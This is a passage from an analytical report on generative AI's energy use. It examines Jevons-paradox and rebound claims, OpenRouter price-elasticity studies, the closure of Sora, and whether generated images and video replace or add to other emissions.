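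The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because cumulative revenue can only rise and both companies' electricity use also rose, so many other explanations would fit just as well. Sharma also defines efficiency as revenue per unit of energy, so a company counts as more efficient when it raises its advertising prices, even if its servers work exactly as before. The model is therefore more persuasive about reinvestment than about the effect of better engineering.

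### Who expects backfire from AI?

Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the term "Jevons paradox". The IEA uses it for efficiency gains that lead more people to adopt AI, which describes any rebound, even one of 5 per cent. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German computing society Gesellschaft für Informatik, treat "rebound effect" and "Jevons' Paradox" as two names for one thing, as do Wiesner and colleagues. Readers therefore can't always tell whether these writers expect increased use to cancel a fifth of the saving or more than all of it.

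The case for backfire needs several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Few people dispute that efficiency makes AI much cheaper to run. The IEA cites industry reports that the cost of generating a token of text has fallen by orders of magnitude in a few years. Better software and newer chips both contributed. Much of the gain came from getting more work out of each chip, which lowered the cost along with the energy use.

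**Companies use the savings to expand.** Schön and colleagues argue that market pressure leads AI companies to put savings into larger models and new markets. Their clearest example is Meta, which reported in 2022 that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". Meta's explanation is useful evidence because the company could see its own workloads, but it includes no measurement of how much growth the gains caused, and it predates the boom in image and video tools.

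The IEA adds that competition pushes companies to offer more capable models than a task needs. Using these models takes more energy per item, an increase that the formula with η leaves out.

Wiesner and colleagues make the boldest version of the claim that demand for computing doesn't run out. They argue that earlier waves of computing slowed down when markets matured and people had as much as they wanted. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps, can keep improving their answers with more computing, so there is no natural stopping point. They expect that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, companies would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

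Their argument is about reasoning, and it doesn't carry over directly to images and video, which have to please human viewers who can see only so much detail and have only so many hours. For video, though, the limit on viewing time is very far away. If everyone in the world watched an hour of newly generated five-second clips a day, and no two people shared a clip, that would take nearly 6 trillion clips a day, over 100,000 times the rough estimate of 40 million today. The limit is much nearer for clips that people request one by one, because someone has to think of each request and check the result.

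Wiesner and colleagues also argue that efficiency gains are running into physical limits. This supports their conclusion that energy use will rise, but it weakens the case for rebound, because rebound depends on efficiency gains. Recent software gains in video suggest those limits are still some way off.

The premise that efficiency causes the growth in total use has the least support. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), a study of the energy, water and carbon footprint of language models, asserts that total use grows far faster than efficiency per task improves, in line with the Jevons paradox. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth.

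Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although the chips had become more efficient. The increase shows strong demand for computing, but customers might have bought even more chips if each one had done less work.

Luccioni and colleagues call it "highly plausible" that efficiency will raise AI's total resource use, but they don't claim to have proved it. They acknowledge that growth due to AI is hard to separate from growth that would have happened anyway, and they say the Jevons paradox holds only under certain conditions. They want companies to disclose where they use AI and for what.

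Luccioni and colleagues also give a fair account of two doubts. Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink" as models, chips and data centres improved. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres has instead risen sharply, though training is only part of it. Koomey and Masanet pointed out in 2021 that the runaway electricity use forecast during the internet boom around 2000 did not happen. They blamed the error on poor data and on methods that overlooked how fast efficiency was improving. Their warning about forecasts still applies, but as Luccioni and colleagues reply, AI need not follow the earlier pattern.

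The IEA names the Jevons paradox and expects AI's electricity use to rise in the near term even as efficiency improves rapidly. But it lists reasoning, agents and video as separate causes of that rise, and it doesn't estimate how much is due to lower costs. Its High Efficiency Case assumes faster efficiency gains than its central projection but the same demand for AI and digital services. This leaves out any extra rebound, so the electricity saving in that case is the most that better efficiency could deliver.

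### Would a tax stop it?

People who expect backfire often want limits on energy use instead of more efficiency. Wiesner and colleagues propose caps on data centres' energy use, or taxes high enough to cover the environmental damage. A cap limits the total whatever the elasticity is.

A tax on electricity affects demand for clips only through their price, so its effect depends on electricity's share of the cost. If that share is a tenth, a tax that doubled the price of electricity would raise the price of a clip by only 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.1, people would then make about 10 per cent fewer clips. The tax would also give companies a reason to save electricity, and savings of that kind are the least likely to rebound.

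## Does use grow faster than cost falls?

The best evidence comes from text models. When one company cuts its price, its use grows about as fast as the price falls, and much of that growth is customers switching from rivals. Use probably grows more slowly than the price falls when the whole market gets cheaper. That would be a sizeable rebound but not backfire, which requires a price elasticity above 1. The evidence covers only days or months, so the response over several years could be stronger. There seems to be no published estimate for images and video, and many users of those tools pay nothing.

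### The best estimate

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so several companies sell access to the same one, often at very different prices. Comparing these providers avoids a common problem in price studies, that better products both cost more and sell more.

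The data give the number of tokens each provider processed each day for each open model, its price, its speed, the delay before it responds and the longest request it accepts. In simplified form, the equation is

log(tokens) = −η × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and request length + fixed effects

The fixed effects are constants that account for differences not recorded in the data, such as a model's quality or a provider's reputation. Demirer and colleagues tried three sets of them, each with the same 32,539 observations.

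| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity η | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | Better models cost more and attract more use |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | Cheaper providers may be better in other ways |
| The model on that date, and each provider's usual popularity for that model | 1.11 | Customers may only be switching provider |

The last estimate, 1.11, has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. At 1.11, a tenfold price cut would raise use 13-fold. If energy per token also fell tenfold, total energy use would rise by 29 per cent.

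But 1.11 is the elasticity for one provider's sales of one model. Suppose two providers each sell 100 tokens and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. It now sells 111, including 8 that its rival used to sell. Its elasticity is 1.1, but total sales have risen only from 200 to 203. The average price fell by about 5 per cent and use rose by 1.5 per cent, so the market's elasticity is about 0.3.

The third comparison makes this problem worse because it removes everything that affects all of a model's providers on the same day. If every provider halved its price overnight and use tripled, the estimate of η wouldn't change. Some of the measured response may not come from customers' choices, since OpenRouter's software can pick the provider automatically, partly based on price.

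Demirer and colleagues therefore read a figure just above 1 as evidence against backfire in the short run. They leave the long run open, because companies take time to decide where to use AI, and years of falling prices may bring in uses that a week's discount can't. They lean towards that possibility in the version they later published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes a passage from it where they argue that tasks too expensive to automate a year ago are now worth automating.

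Lisk (2026), of New York University's Stern business school, applied a different method to weekly OpenRouter data and found an average elasticity of about 0.78. At that elasticity, a tenfold price cut would raise use sixfold and total energy would fall by 40 per cent. Lisk also found that customers switch mostly among open models or among proprietary models. A price change shifted about 15 times as much use within each group as between the two.

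Both studies cover OpenRouter's customers, who are mainly app developers and use nearly half of their tokens for programming. Someone making a birthday clip may respond to price differently.

### What happens when a new model is cheap

Releases of new models provide some evidence that low prices expand the market. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not the most capable model, seemed to add to total use instead. So did xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app. It took a large share of the market within a week, while use of the other leading models followed its earlier trend.

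Demirer and colleagues looked only at the 20 days before and after each release, with no comparison group. Developers may also have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere to get a cheap model, which would raise use on OpenRouter even if their total AI use did not grow.

Customers can also respond to lower prices by choosing better models. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept moving to better models. If price roughly tracks chip time, the average token took about as much energy at the end of the year as at the start, and any increase in use raised total energy use.

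### The GPT-5.6 discounts

From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI gave customers who bought through OpenRouter a 50 per cent discount on two of its new text models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. On 30 July it also cut its list prices by 20 per cent for Terra and 80 per cent for Luna, so for most of the discount period Terra cost these customers 60 per cent less than before and Luna 90 per cent less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares use during the discount with use in the weeks before it. A third model, Sol, stayed at full price and served as a control. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

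| Model | Price, share of original | Use | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

Terra's customers responded more strongly than Luna's for the size of the price cut, even though Luna's 13.8-fold rise was larger. Luna's elasticity is almost the same as the one Demirer and colleagues found.

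These figures include a lot of switching. Terra and Luna went from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, and about three-quarters of that gain was share lost by other companies' models. A model can lose share even when nobody uses it less, so total traffic is more informative. If use of every other model had stayed the same, the extra Terra and Luna tokens would have increased OpenRouter's total traffic by about 8 per cent. Some of that increase may have come from developers who used to buy directly from OpenAI and moved to get the discount.

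The baseline is also weak because all three models launched on 9 July, and use of a new model tends to grow in its first weeks whatever its price. Sol's slow growth suggests this effect was small, but Sol was the most expensive of the three and may have attracted different customers.

Use followed price even less closely after the discount ended. Both prices doubled, yet total use over the next six days was 1.38 times the average during the discount. Only 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried Terra or Luna kept using either model, and OpenRouter infers that those who stayed were much larger than the typical customer. Six days is a short period, and OpenAI gave Sol its own 50 per cent discount in the middle of it. Still, use rose after prices did, so something other than price was driving much of it.

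### Why higher spending isn't proof

A simpler argument for backfire is based on companies' spending. The *Fortune* article *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action".

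The two figures cover different periods, so they can't show how spending responded to the price. The article also cites figures from the consultancy Bain that cover a single period. Between December 2024 and December 2025, token costs halved and the number of tokens used grew by 450 per cent, to 5.5 times its earlier level. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about 2.5, more than twice the estimate of 1.1 from Demirer and colleagues. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would have roughly doubled use, and the remaining growth of about 2.6 times would need another explanation.

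Bain's analysts suggested some reasons for the growth in AI use. Companies upgraded to newer models instead of keeping the old ones and spending less, and AI agents used more tokens per request. Some employers, including Meta and Amazon, encouraged their staff to use more AI. Cheaper tokens made all of this more affordable, but better models and pressure from managers would have raised use even at constant prices.

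The monthly data have the same problem. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a service similar to OpenRouter. In July 2026 the average price customers paid per token fell by 13.6 per cent and their spending rose by 37 per cent, so they used about 59 per cent more tokens. Taken at face value, that is an elasticity above 3. But the average price also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model, even if no company cuts its prices, and in July the low-cost Chinese developer DeepSeek became the service's second-largest supplier.

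Spending can rise without a rise in energy use if customers pay more for models that take little extra chip time, or if sellers raise their margins. Energy use can also rise while spending stays flat. Uber, for example, spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. An employee who always reaches the cap will use twice as many tokens when the price halves. That is an elasticity of exactly 1, so if energy per token also halves, total energy use stays the same.

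### Price cuts for video

Companies have cut the price of video generation several times, but nobody seems to have published the number of clips made before and after a cut. In April 2026 Google lowered the price of its Veo 3.1 Fast model from $0.15 to $0.10 per second, according to Skila AI (2026), a technology site. If the energy per clip also fell by a third, total energy would rise only if customers made more than 1.5 times as many clips. On the same assumption, the 30 per cent cut to Omni Flash in November would raise total energy only if they made more than about 1.4 times as many.

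Even if Google released its clip counts, they wouldn't settle the question. OpenAI had announced two weeks before the April cut that it was closing Sora, so some of Google's new customers would have come from Sora. Google had also just launched Veo 3.1 Lite at $0.05 per second, which would have drawn customers away from Fast. A proper test would need several months of clip counts for all the main services and a comparison with similar tools whose prices didn't change.

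The data on volume are too rough to show whether use grows faster than cost falls. Coignion and colleagues found usable disclosures from only a few video companies, mostly running totals over periods that don't match. For two other services, Sora and HeyGen, they had to collect their own daily counts by recording Sora's public feed and the counter on HeyGen's website.

### When the price is zero

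Price elasticity works badly for free tools, because the formula N ∝ p^(−η) predicts that use (N) grows without limit as the price (p) approaches zero, for any positive elasticity η. In practice, effort, waiting time and the tool's own limits keep use far below that.

Many subscriptions include a monthly allowance of use. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), which examined the pricing pages of AI products in September 2026, lists the video generator Runway and the image generator Krea among products that give subscribers a pool of credits to spend across all features. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, adds a separate limit on video minutes. Midjourney, an image generator, offers a limited allowance plus an unmetered mode. Subscribers with credits left pay nothing extra for another clip. Once they run out, they may have to buy a bigger plan, or may be unable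 to make another clip at any price until the next month.

When users pay nothing, the company's limit on clips per user matters more than the price. Suppose a free tool has a million daily users, of whom 800,000 want one clip a day and 200,000 want ten. The tool allows each user three clips a day, and engineers cut the energy per clip from 100 Wh to 50 Wh.

| Daily limit | Energy per clip | Clips a day | Total a day |
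|---|---|---|---|
| 3, before the saving | 100 Wh | 1.4 million | 140 MWh |
| 3 | 50 Wh | 1.4 million | 70 MWh |
| 6 | 50 Wh | 2.0 million | 100 MWh |
| None | 50 Wh | 2.8 million | 140 MWh |

If the company keeps the limit, it keeps the whole saving. If it doubles the limit, the rebound is 43 per cent. Removing the limit only brings total energy use back to its old level, because no user wants more than ten clips. For the total to rise further, the company would have to attract new users or make more clips per request.

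Some companies make several clips per request. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported that its Grok Imagine tool rendered 1.245 billion clips in the 30 days before 2 February 2026, or 41.5 million a day. According to Coignion and colleagues, the tool renders about four versions for each prompt, so users made roughly 10 million requests a day. xAI's choice to render several versions nearly quadruples the energy per request.

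It also means that one service made slightly more clips than the middle estimate of 40 million a day for the whole world, so the true number is probably above that estimate, though still within its threefold margin of error. The electricity total changes less, because Coignion and colleagues' average energy per clip is less than half the 100 Wh used in the estimate.

### The rise and fall of Sora

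OpenAI first showed Sora, its video model, in February 2024, and launched it as a phone app at the end of September 2025. The app let people put themselves and their friends into short videos and share them in a feed. It passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), and Axios reported that it reached that number faster than ChatGPT had.

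OpenAI limited use from the start. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, people with an invitation could make about five free ten-second clips a day. Subscribers paying $20 a month could make a limited number of 15-second clips at 720p, and those paying $200 could use the better Sora 2 Pro model for clips of up to 25 seconds at 1080p.

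Interest in Sora faded within months. Monthly downloads fell from 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora After Burning $15M Per Day on Video Generation*. Kotaku and other outlets relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000. Between February and April 2026, Coignion and colleagues recorded about 61,000 new public clips a day in Sora's feed, roughly one for every eight daily users. This count excludes private clips, so the real output was higher.

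The reported costs differ by a factor of 15. The *Journal*, citing a person familiar with the matter, put the loss at roughly $1 million a day. The $15 million in AI Productivity's headline is the earlier outside estimate from *Forbes*, which assumed that a ten-second clip cost $1.30 to make. Several websites have since repeated that estimate as fact.

The number of users makes the higher figure hard to believe. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day. Even at the peak of about a million daily users, each would have had to make more than eleven clips a day, more than twice the free allowance. A million dollars would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users. The $1.30 is a guess, but the lower loss fits the known number of users much better.

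On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer interface. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before either company paid the other.

Cost was only one of the reasons OpenAI closed Sora. The Decoder, a technology news site, also listed copyright problems, fears that low-quality clips would damage OpenAI's brand, and competition from Anthropic in the more profitable markets for coding and business tools. OpenAI told Engadget that it was narrowing its focus as "compute demand grows". It had reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud, before it announced the closure. It also cancelled training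 runs for new video models, which made the electricity for those runs available for other work too.

Sora is good evidence that a free product can run out of willing users. At $1.30 a clip, the reported loss implies that users made only about a third of the free clips they were allowed. Half of the users left while clips were still free. But they had other tools to go to. By the time Sora closed, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on a public leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, and Grok Imagine was rendering tens of millions of clips a day while Sora was shrinking. Sora's decline is therefore weak evidence that demand for AI video as a whole had stopped growing.

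Closing Sora also probably saved very little electricity. If the whole $1 million a day went on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it paid for about 21,000 chips running day and night. Including their share of the electricity for servers and buildings, those chips would have used 450 to 700 MWh a day, or about 0.2 TWh a year. Switching them off would have saved all of that, but OpenAI used them for Spud instead.

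### Why freed chips keep running

A company has a strong reason to keep its chips busy, because most of a chip's cost is its purchase price, which the company bears whether or not the chip is working. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, attributes a large part of the cost of serving AI models to hardware depreciation. The electricity to run an H100 costs only 7 to 11 cents an hour, so any job that pays more than that is better than leaving the chip idle.

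Demand for video also varies during the day. Coignion and colleagues found that the average rate of generation was 62 per cent of the rate in the five busiest hours for Sora, and 46 per cent for HeyGen. If a service kept enough chips for its busiest hours and used them for nothing else, 38 to 54 per cent of its capacity would go unused on average.

Companies can fill those gaps with work that doesn't have to start immediately. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) describes how a provider could sell its spare capacity at a price that changes with demand. Buyers give a deadline instead of a start time, so the provider can run their work when demand is low. Clips suit this because people already wait minutes for them, and a clip made when demand is low doesn't require the company to buy another chip.

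Once every chip is busy, the number of chips limits total energy use, so in the short run price elasticity affects what the chips produce more than how much electricity they use.

The industry can't get past this limit quickly. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90 per cent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Coignion and colleagues, who cite these figures from Epoch AI, point out that expanding the supply of either requires new factories, which take years to build.

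### What drives new construction

Over several years companies can buy more chips, and then elasticity matters again:

chips needed = number of items × chip time per item ÷ hours each chip works

Companies need more chips under the same condition that causes backfire. But they have to order chips and data centres before they know how many clips people will make, so they order for the demand they expect. The investor Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said in 2026 that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking".

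Reasonable forecasts for video could differ by a factor of hundreds. Coignion and colleagues modelled text-to-video services in 2030 under three assumptions about use, assuming the same improvements in chips and software each time.

| Use by 2030 | Clips a year | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, length and resolution as in 2026 | 7 billion | 38,000 | 0.4 TWh |
| 12.8 times as many clips, longer and sharper | 92 billion | 3.2 million | 54 TWh |
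| 60 times as many clips, longer and sharper | 430 billion | 14.9 million | 250 TWh |

The last case would need 37.5 GW at its peak, about one and a half times the 25 GW of AI servers that factories can make in a year. To keep emissions at their 2026 level in the middle case, software would have to become about 1,100 times as efficient as the public code for Wan. The best laboratory results so far are around 300 times as efficient.

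Coignion and colleagues chose the growth in clips instead of deriving it from prices, so these scenarios don't test the rebound argument. They acknowledge that more efficient generation could raise demand in ways their model leaves out. The scenarios do show that the assumed growth in use, length and resolution affects emissions far more than the choice between plausible rates of efficiency improvement. Even if software efficiency improved by 30 per cent a year, three times the rate they assumed, emissions in the middle case would rise 27-fold.

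Demand for video may also have little influence on what companies build, since video accounts for a small share of the electricity they use. OpenAI still wanted more chips as it gave up Sora, one of the best-known video tools. On the day it told staff about the closure, it also told them that Sam Altman would hand over some of his duties to concentrate on raising money and securing data centres.

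## Do generated images and clips replace other energy use or add to it?

Generated images and clips do both. A clip can save energy when it replaces a film shoot or weeks of computer rendering. But most generated images and clips probably replace nothing, because nobody would have paid an artist or a film crew to make them.

Generating images and clips raises data-centre electricity use whether or not it replaces other energy use. If an agency generates a beach scene instead of flying a crew abroad, it saves mostly jet fuel, while the electricity for the clips still adds to the total used for generation. Studies of replacement therefore usually compare carbon emissions, which cover both fuel and electricity.

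### A scene for a streaming series

The best-documented case of replacement is a visual-effects job that the Carbon Trust studied. A crew had filmed a fast-moving, 53-second scene against a plain background, and the studio used generative tools to add a more complex setting that would have been hard to film. Its back-up plan was traditional rendering, in which artists build the setting as a 3D model and computers calculate every frame, so the comparison is with a method the studio might really have used.

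The measurement covers the work from when the studio received the footage to the finished scene at 2160p. It includes the artists' computers, cloud services, a share of model training and the manufacture of the hardware. It leaves out the shoot and the early work on the footage, which would have been practically the same with either method.

| | Generative tools | Traditional rendering |
|---|---|---|
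| Clips generated | 2,137 | none |
| Workstation time | 2,935 hours | 66,000 to 201,000 hours |
| Workstation electricity | 794 kWh | 16,800 to 51,100 kWh |
| Emissions on the American grid | 0.9 to 2.1 tonnes | 8.5 to 25 tonnes |

The studio made 687 of the clips on cloud services, which adds about 340 kWh at the Carbon Trust's estimate of 494 Wh per clip. Enlarging 87 clips to the final resolution adds perhaps 20 to 130 kWh, bringing the total to roughly 1,200 kWh. Rendering uses 14 to 43 times as much. Emissions fall by less, partly because training could account for 12 to 57 per cent of the generative total, but the highest estimate for generation is a quarter of the lowest for rendering. The Carbon Trust estimates that making three times as many clips would have emitted 2.0 to 5.5 tonnes, still below the rendering range.

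The rendering figure is the weaker half of the comparison because the studio measured the electricity for its own clips but never rendered the scene. It estimated the rendering hours from similar past projects. For the scene's 1,272 frames, the estimate works out to 52 to 158 hours of computer time per finished frame, including every repeat after a producer asked for a change. That is a lot, but at the same power, rendering would have to take less than four hours a frame to use as little electricity as the generative tools.

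The Carbon Trust nevertheless declines to generalise from the case. It covers one scene, and the studio made fairly few attempts. The cloud figures rely on a single energy model, which Delavande and colleagues built for Wan. The Carbon Trust also examined a case in which a British team generates clips at 1080p in American data centres instead of rendering on its own workstations. The higher resolution raises the energy per clip and the British grid is cleaner than the American one, so the two methods' emissions are too close to tell which is lower.

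Generated video might replace an aerial shot or one that requires a lot of travel, which could save substantial energy. A documentary maker might instead generate realistic historical scenes that the budget would never have covered, and all of the energy used would be extra.

### The illustrator's footprint

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) made a much bolder claim of replacement for still images, calculating in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* that an AI system emits 310 to 2,900 times less carbon per image than a human illustrator.

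The study estimated that generating an image with AI emits about 2 grams of CO2e. Its Midjourney figure is based on a remark by the company's chief executive that an image takes thousands of trillions of operations, perhaps as many as 50,000 trillion. At the upper figure, an Nvidia A100 chip would need 40 seconds and about 4.5 Wh per image.

For the human side, they divided the average price of an illustration ($200) by an illustrator's average hourly rate ($62.50) to get 3.2 hours of work. They then took the yearly emissions of an average American, 15 tonnes, and charged the picture with 3.2 hours' worth:

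15,000 kg ÷ 8,760 hours × 3.2 hours ≈ 5.5 kg

The result for an illustrator in India is about 0.7 kg, because average emissions there are much lower.

In VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?*, Luccioni objected that a person's whole footprint can't be attributed to their profession. Stefan Pauliuk made the same point in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, noting that the yearly figure includes holiday travel and home heating, which have nothing to do with drawing. Those emissions continue if the commission goes to a machine, because the illustrator still eats and heats the house. Pauliuk objected to the method, but he did expect AI to perform much better per item.

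The saving is smaller if we count only the energy use that would stop. Tomlinson and colleagues put a laptop's power use at 75 W, so 3.2 hours of drawing uses 240 Wh. Suppose a client instead spends ten minutes at a laptop and generates ten images at 1.5 Wh each. The laptop uses 12.5 Wh and the images use 15 Wh, for a total of 27.5 Wh, or about a ninth of the illustrator's 240 Wh. That is still a good saving if the client is happy with the picture, but it is far less than a thousandfold.

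Pauliuk's other objection is that the comparison assumes one AI picture replaces one human picture of equal quality. In practice people generate a batch and choose one, and because the pictures are so cheap, they also make many that no illustrator would have drawn. If each of the roughly one billion images people generate every day replaced 3.2 hours of work, together they would replace 400 million full-time illustrators. So replacement can account for only a small fraction of the images.

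Tomlinson and colleagues accept that rebound effects could lead to far greater energy demand, but they left them out of their calculation. According to *How carbon-emitting is AI?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, AI's potential emissions come largely from the extra activity it makes possible. That looks right for images. Nearly all of their energy use is additional, though the total is modest because each image takes so little energy.

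### One advertisement, 70,000 clips

Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement is a harder case because it replaced some conventional work but also took many attempts to generate. Five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days, according to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025). That is about 470 clips a day each, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day.

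For a one-minute film, 70,000 clips is nearly 1,200 for every finished second, while the visual-effects studio needed about 40. The true ratio may be lower, because Coca-Cola's *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025) lists two AI films in the campaign, one of 60 seconds and one of 90. If the 70,000 clips cover both, the ratio is about 470 clips a second.

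The number of attempts seems to have risen sharply in a year. *Coca-Cola uses AI to Revive the Iconic 'Holidays Are Coming' Ad*, by the advertising agency Pereira O'Dell, reports that the agency created 5,000 video segments for the 2024 version. Other studios also worked on it, so this count may be incomplete. If the two years' counts are comparable, the energy per clip would have had to fall 14-fold to keep the total the same. Cheap generation also increases the number of finished versions. The 2024 team made 110 of them within a few days, according to TheWrap's *Coca-Cola's Latest Holidays Ad Was Created With AI* (2024).

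Did the 2025 film emit less than a conventional one? AdGreen, which helps advertising producers measure their emissions, found that the average commercial production emitted 6.2 tonnes of CO2, and that productions whose shoot days cost over £50,000 emitted 13.9 tonnes. Those figures come from shots' *AI's power play, and its impact on our world*, an article in an advertising magazine. The answer depends on the energy per clip:

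| Assumption for each clip | Electricity for 70,000 clips | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 Wh, the small Wan model | 6.3 MWh | 2.6 tonnes |
| 150 Wh, a mid-range five-second clip at 720p | 10.5 MWh | 4.3 tonnes |
| 140 g of CO2, the average in AdGreen's calculator | about 24 MWh | 9.8 tonnes |
| 1,000 Wh, Joshi's estimate | 70 MWh | 27 tonnes |

If each clip takes 90 Wh, generating the clips emits less than half as much as an average production. At 1,000 Wh each, it emits about twice as much as an expensive one. On the American grid, the clips would match the average production's emissions at about 220 Wh each and the expensive one's at about 480 Wh. The lower estimate looks more accurate for short clips at 720p, but Coca-Cola hasn't published the clips' length, their resolution or the models used, and a professional team may well have used larger models.

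The table also understates the generated film's footprint because it counts only the clips. Around 100 people worked on the campaign, according to Landymore's *Coke's New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff*. The table leaves out their offices, computers and travel, whereas AdGreen's figures for ordinary productions include things like transport and catering.

It is unclear what Coca-Cola would have done without generated video. Its marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, said that the work took about a month instead of a year and cost less than a traditional shoot, according to The Decoder's *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI*, which suggests that the alternative was a conventional remake. But the film is a new version of a 1995 advertisement, and the company could have shown the old one again. Compared with that option, all the energy used to generate the clips was additional.

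The Italian food brand Terre di Sanvito is a clearer example of the same problem. It used AI to recreate one of its filmed commercials frame for frame. The original emitted 2.18 tonnes and the recreation 0.13 tonnes, according to *Dealing with the environmental impact of AI on advertising production*, an interview with AdGreen's Tom O'Brien for the IPA, a British advertising trade body. The recreation added 0.13 tonnes to the total because the original had already been made. It was also easier than making an advertisement from scratch, because the first production had already settled every shot.

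AI reduces emissions when it means that nobody has to travel. O'Brien gives the example of a commercial that a team films locally, except for one shot that would need a flight. A return business-class flight from London to Cape Town emits about 8 tonnes, as much as 57,000 clips at AdGreen's average.

In about six months, users of AdGreen's calculator logged nearly 400,000 generated clips, with emissions of 56 tonnes. That is equal to nine average commercial productions. If the clips let agencies avoid more than nine shoots, they reduced emissions overall. (AdGreen doesn't count training, and O'Brien says that companies still find it hard to record how much they generate.)

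The same calculation for the whole world uses the rough estimates of 40 million clips a day and 100 Wh per clip. On the American grid, those clips would emit about 1,600 tonnes a day, as much as 265 average commercial productions. Generated video would therefore have to replace about 97,000 shoots of that size a year to offset its emissions. Nobody counts how many it has replaced. Professional users could plausibly save more than they add, but they make only some of the clips, and O'Brien worries that agencies will produce far more footage than they need because generating it is so easy.

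### Making and watching

Most estimates of the energy use of online video are about watching it. The IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) estimated that an hour of streaming in 2019 used about 77 Wh, with 72 per cent used by viewers' devices, 23 per cent by networks and 5 per cent by data centres. The commentary corrected a widely repeated estimate of 6.1 kWh an hour, which was about 80 times too high, partly because someone had confused bits with bytes.

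Up-to-date figures for streaming are hard to find. *Hot Games* (2026), a study of video game emissions, still uses a 2021 Carbon Trust estimate for the delivery of streamed video. Fraunhofer FOKUS (2024), a German research institute, quotes the Carbon Trust's European average of 55 g of CO2e per hour but warns that published values are virtually impossible to compare. They range from 36 to 440 g, according to RESET's *Green Streaming*. The 77 Wh figure is old but remains a usable benchmark.

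At that rate, five seconds of viewing takes about 0.11 Wh:

77 Wh × 5 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.107 Wh

Making the small Wan model's clip takes 90 Wh, as much as about 840 viewings.

| Times people watch the clip | Energy to make it, per view | Making as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 Wh | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.9 Wh | 89% |
| 840 | 0.11 Wh | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 Wh | 8% |
| 1 million | 0.00009 Wh | 0.1% |

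The break-even point depends on the assumptions. Streaming to a phone over WiFi takes 37 Wh an hour, so the clip needs about 1,750 views to break even. If the Carbon Trust's 55 g came from electricity at an assumed 300 g per kWh, an hour would take about 180 Wh and the clip would need about 350 views. Better software lowers the break-even point far more. TurboDiffusion would need 3.8 Wh on a home graphics card, and the clip would then break even after 36 views.

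For a popular clip, then, making it accounts for very little of the total energy, but it accounts for nearly all of it for a birthday greeting that five people watch or an attempt that the maker throws away. Coca-Cola's film falls somewhere between, because it has a huge audience but needed 70,000 clips. At 90 Wh a clip, people would have to watch a minute of the film about 5 million times before watching used as much energy as making it. At 1,000 Wh a clip, they would have to watch a minute of it about 55 million times.

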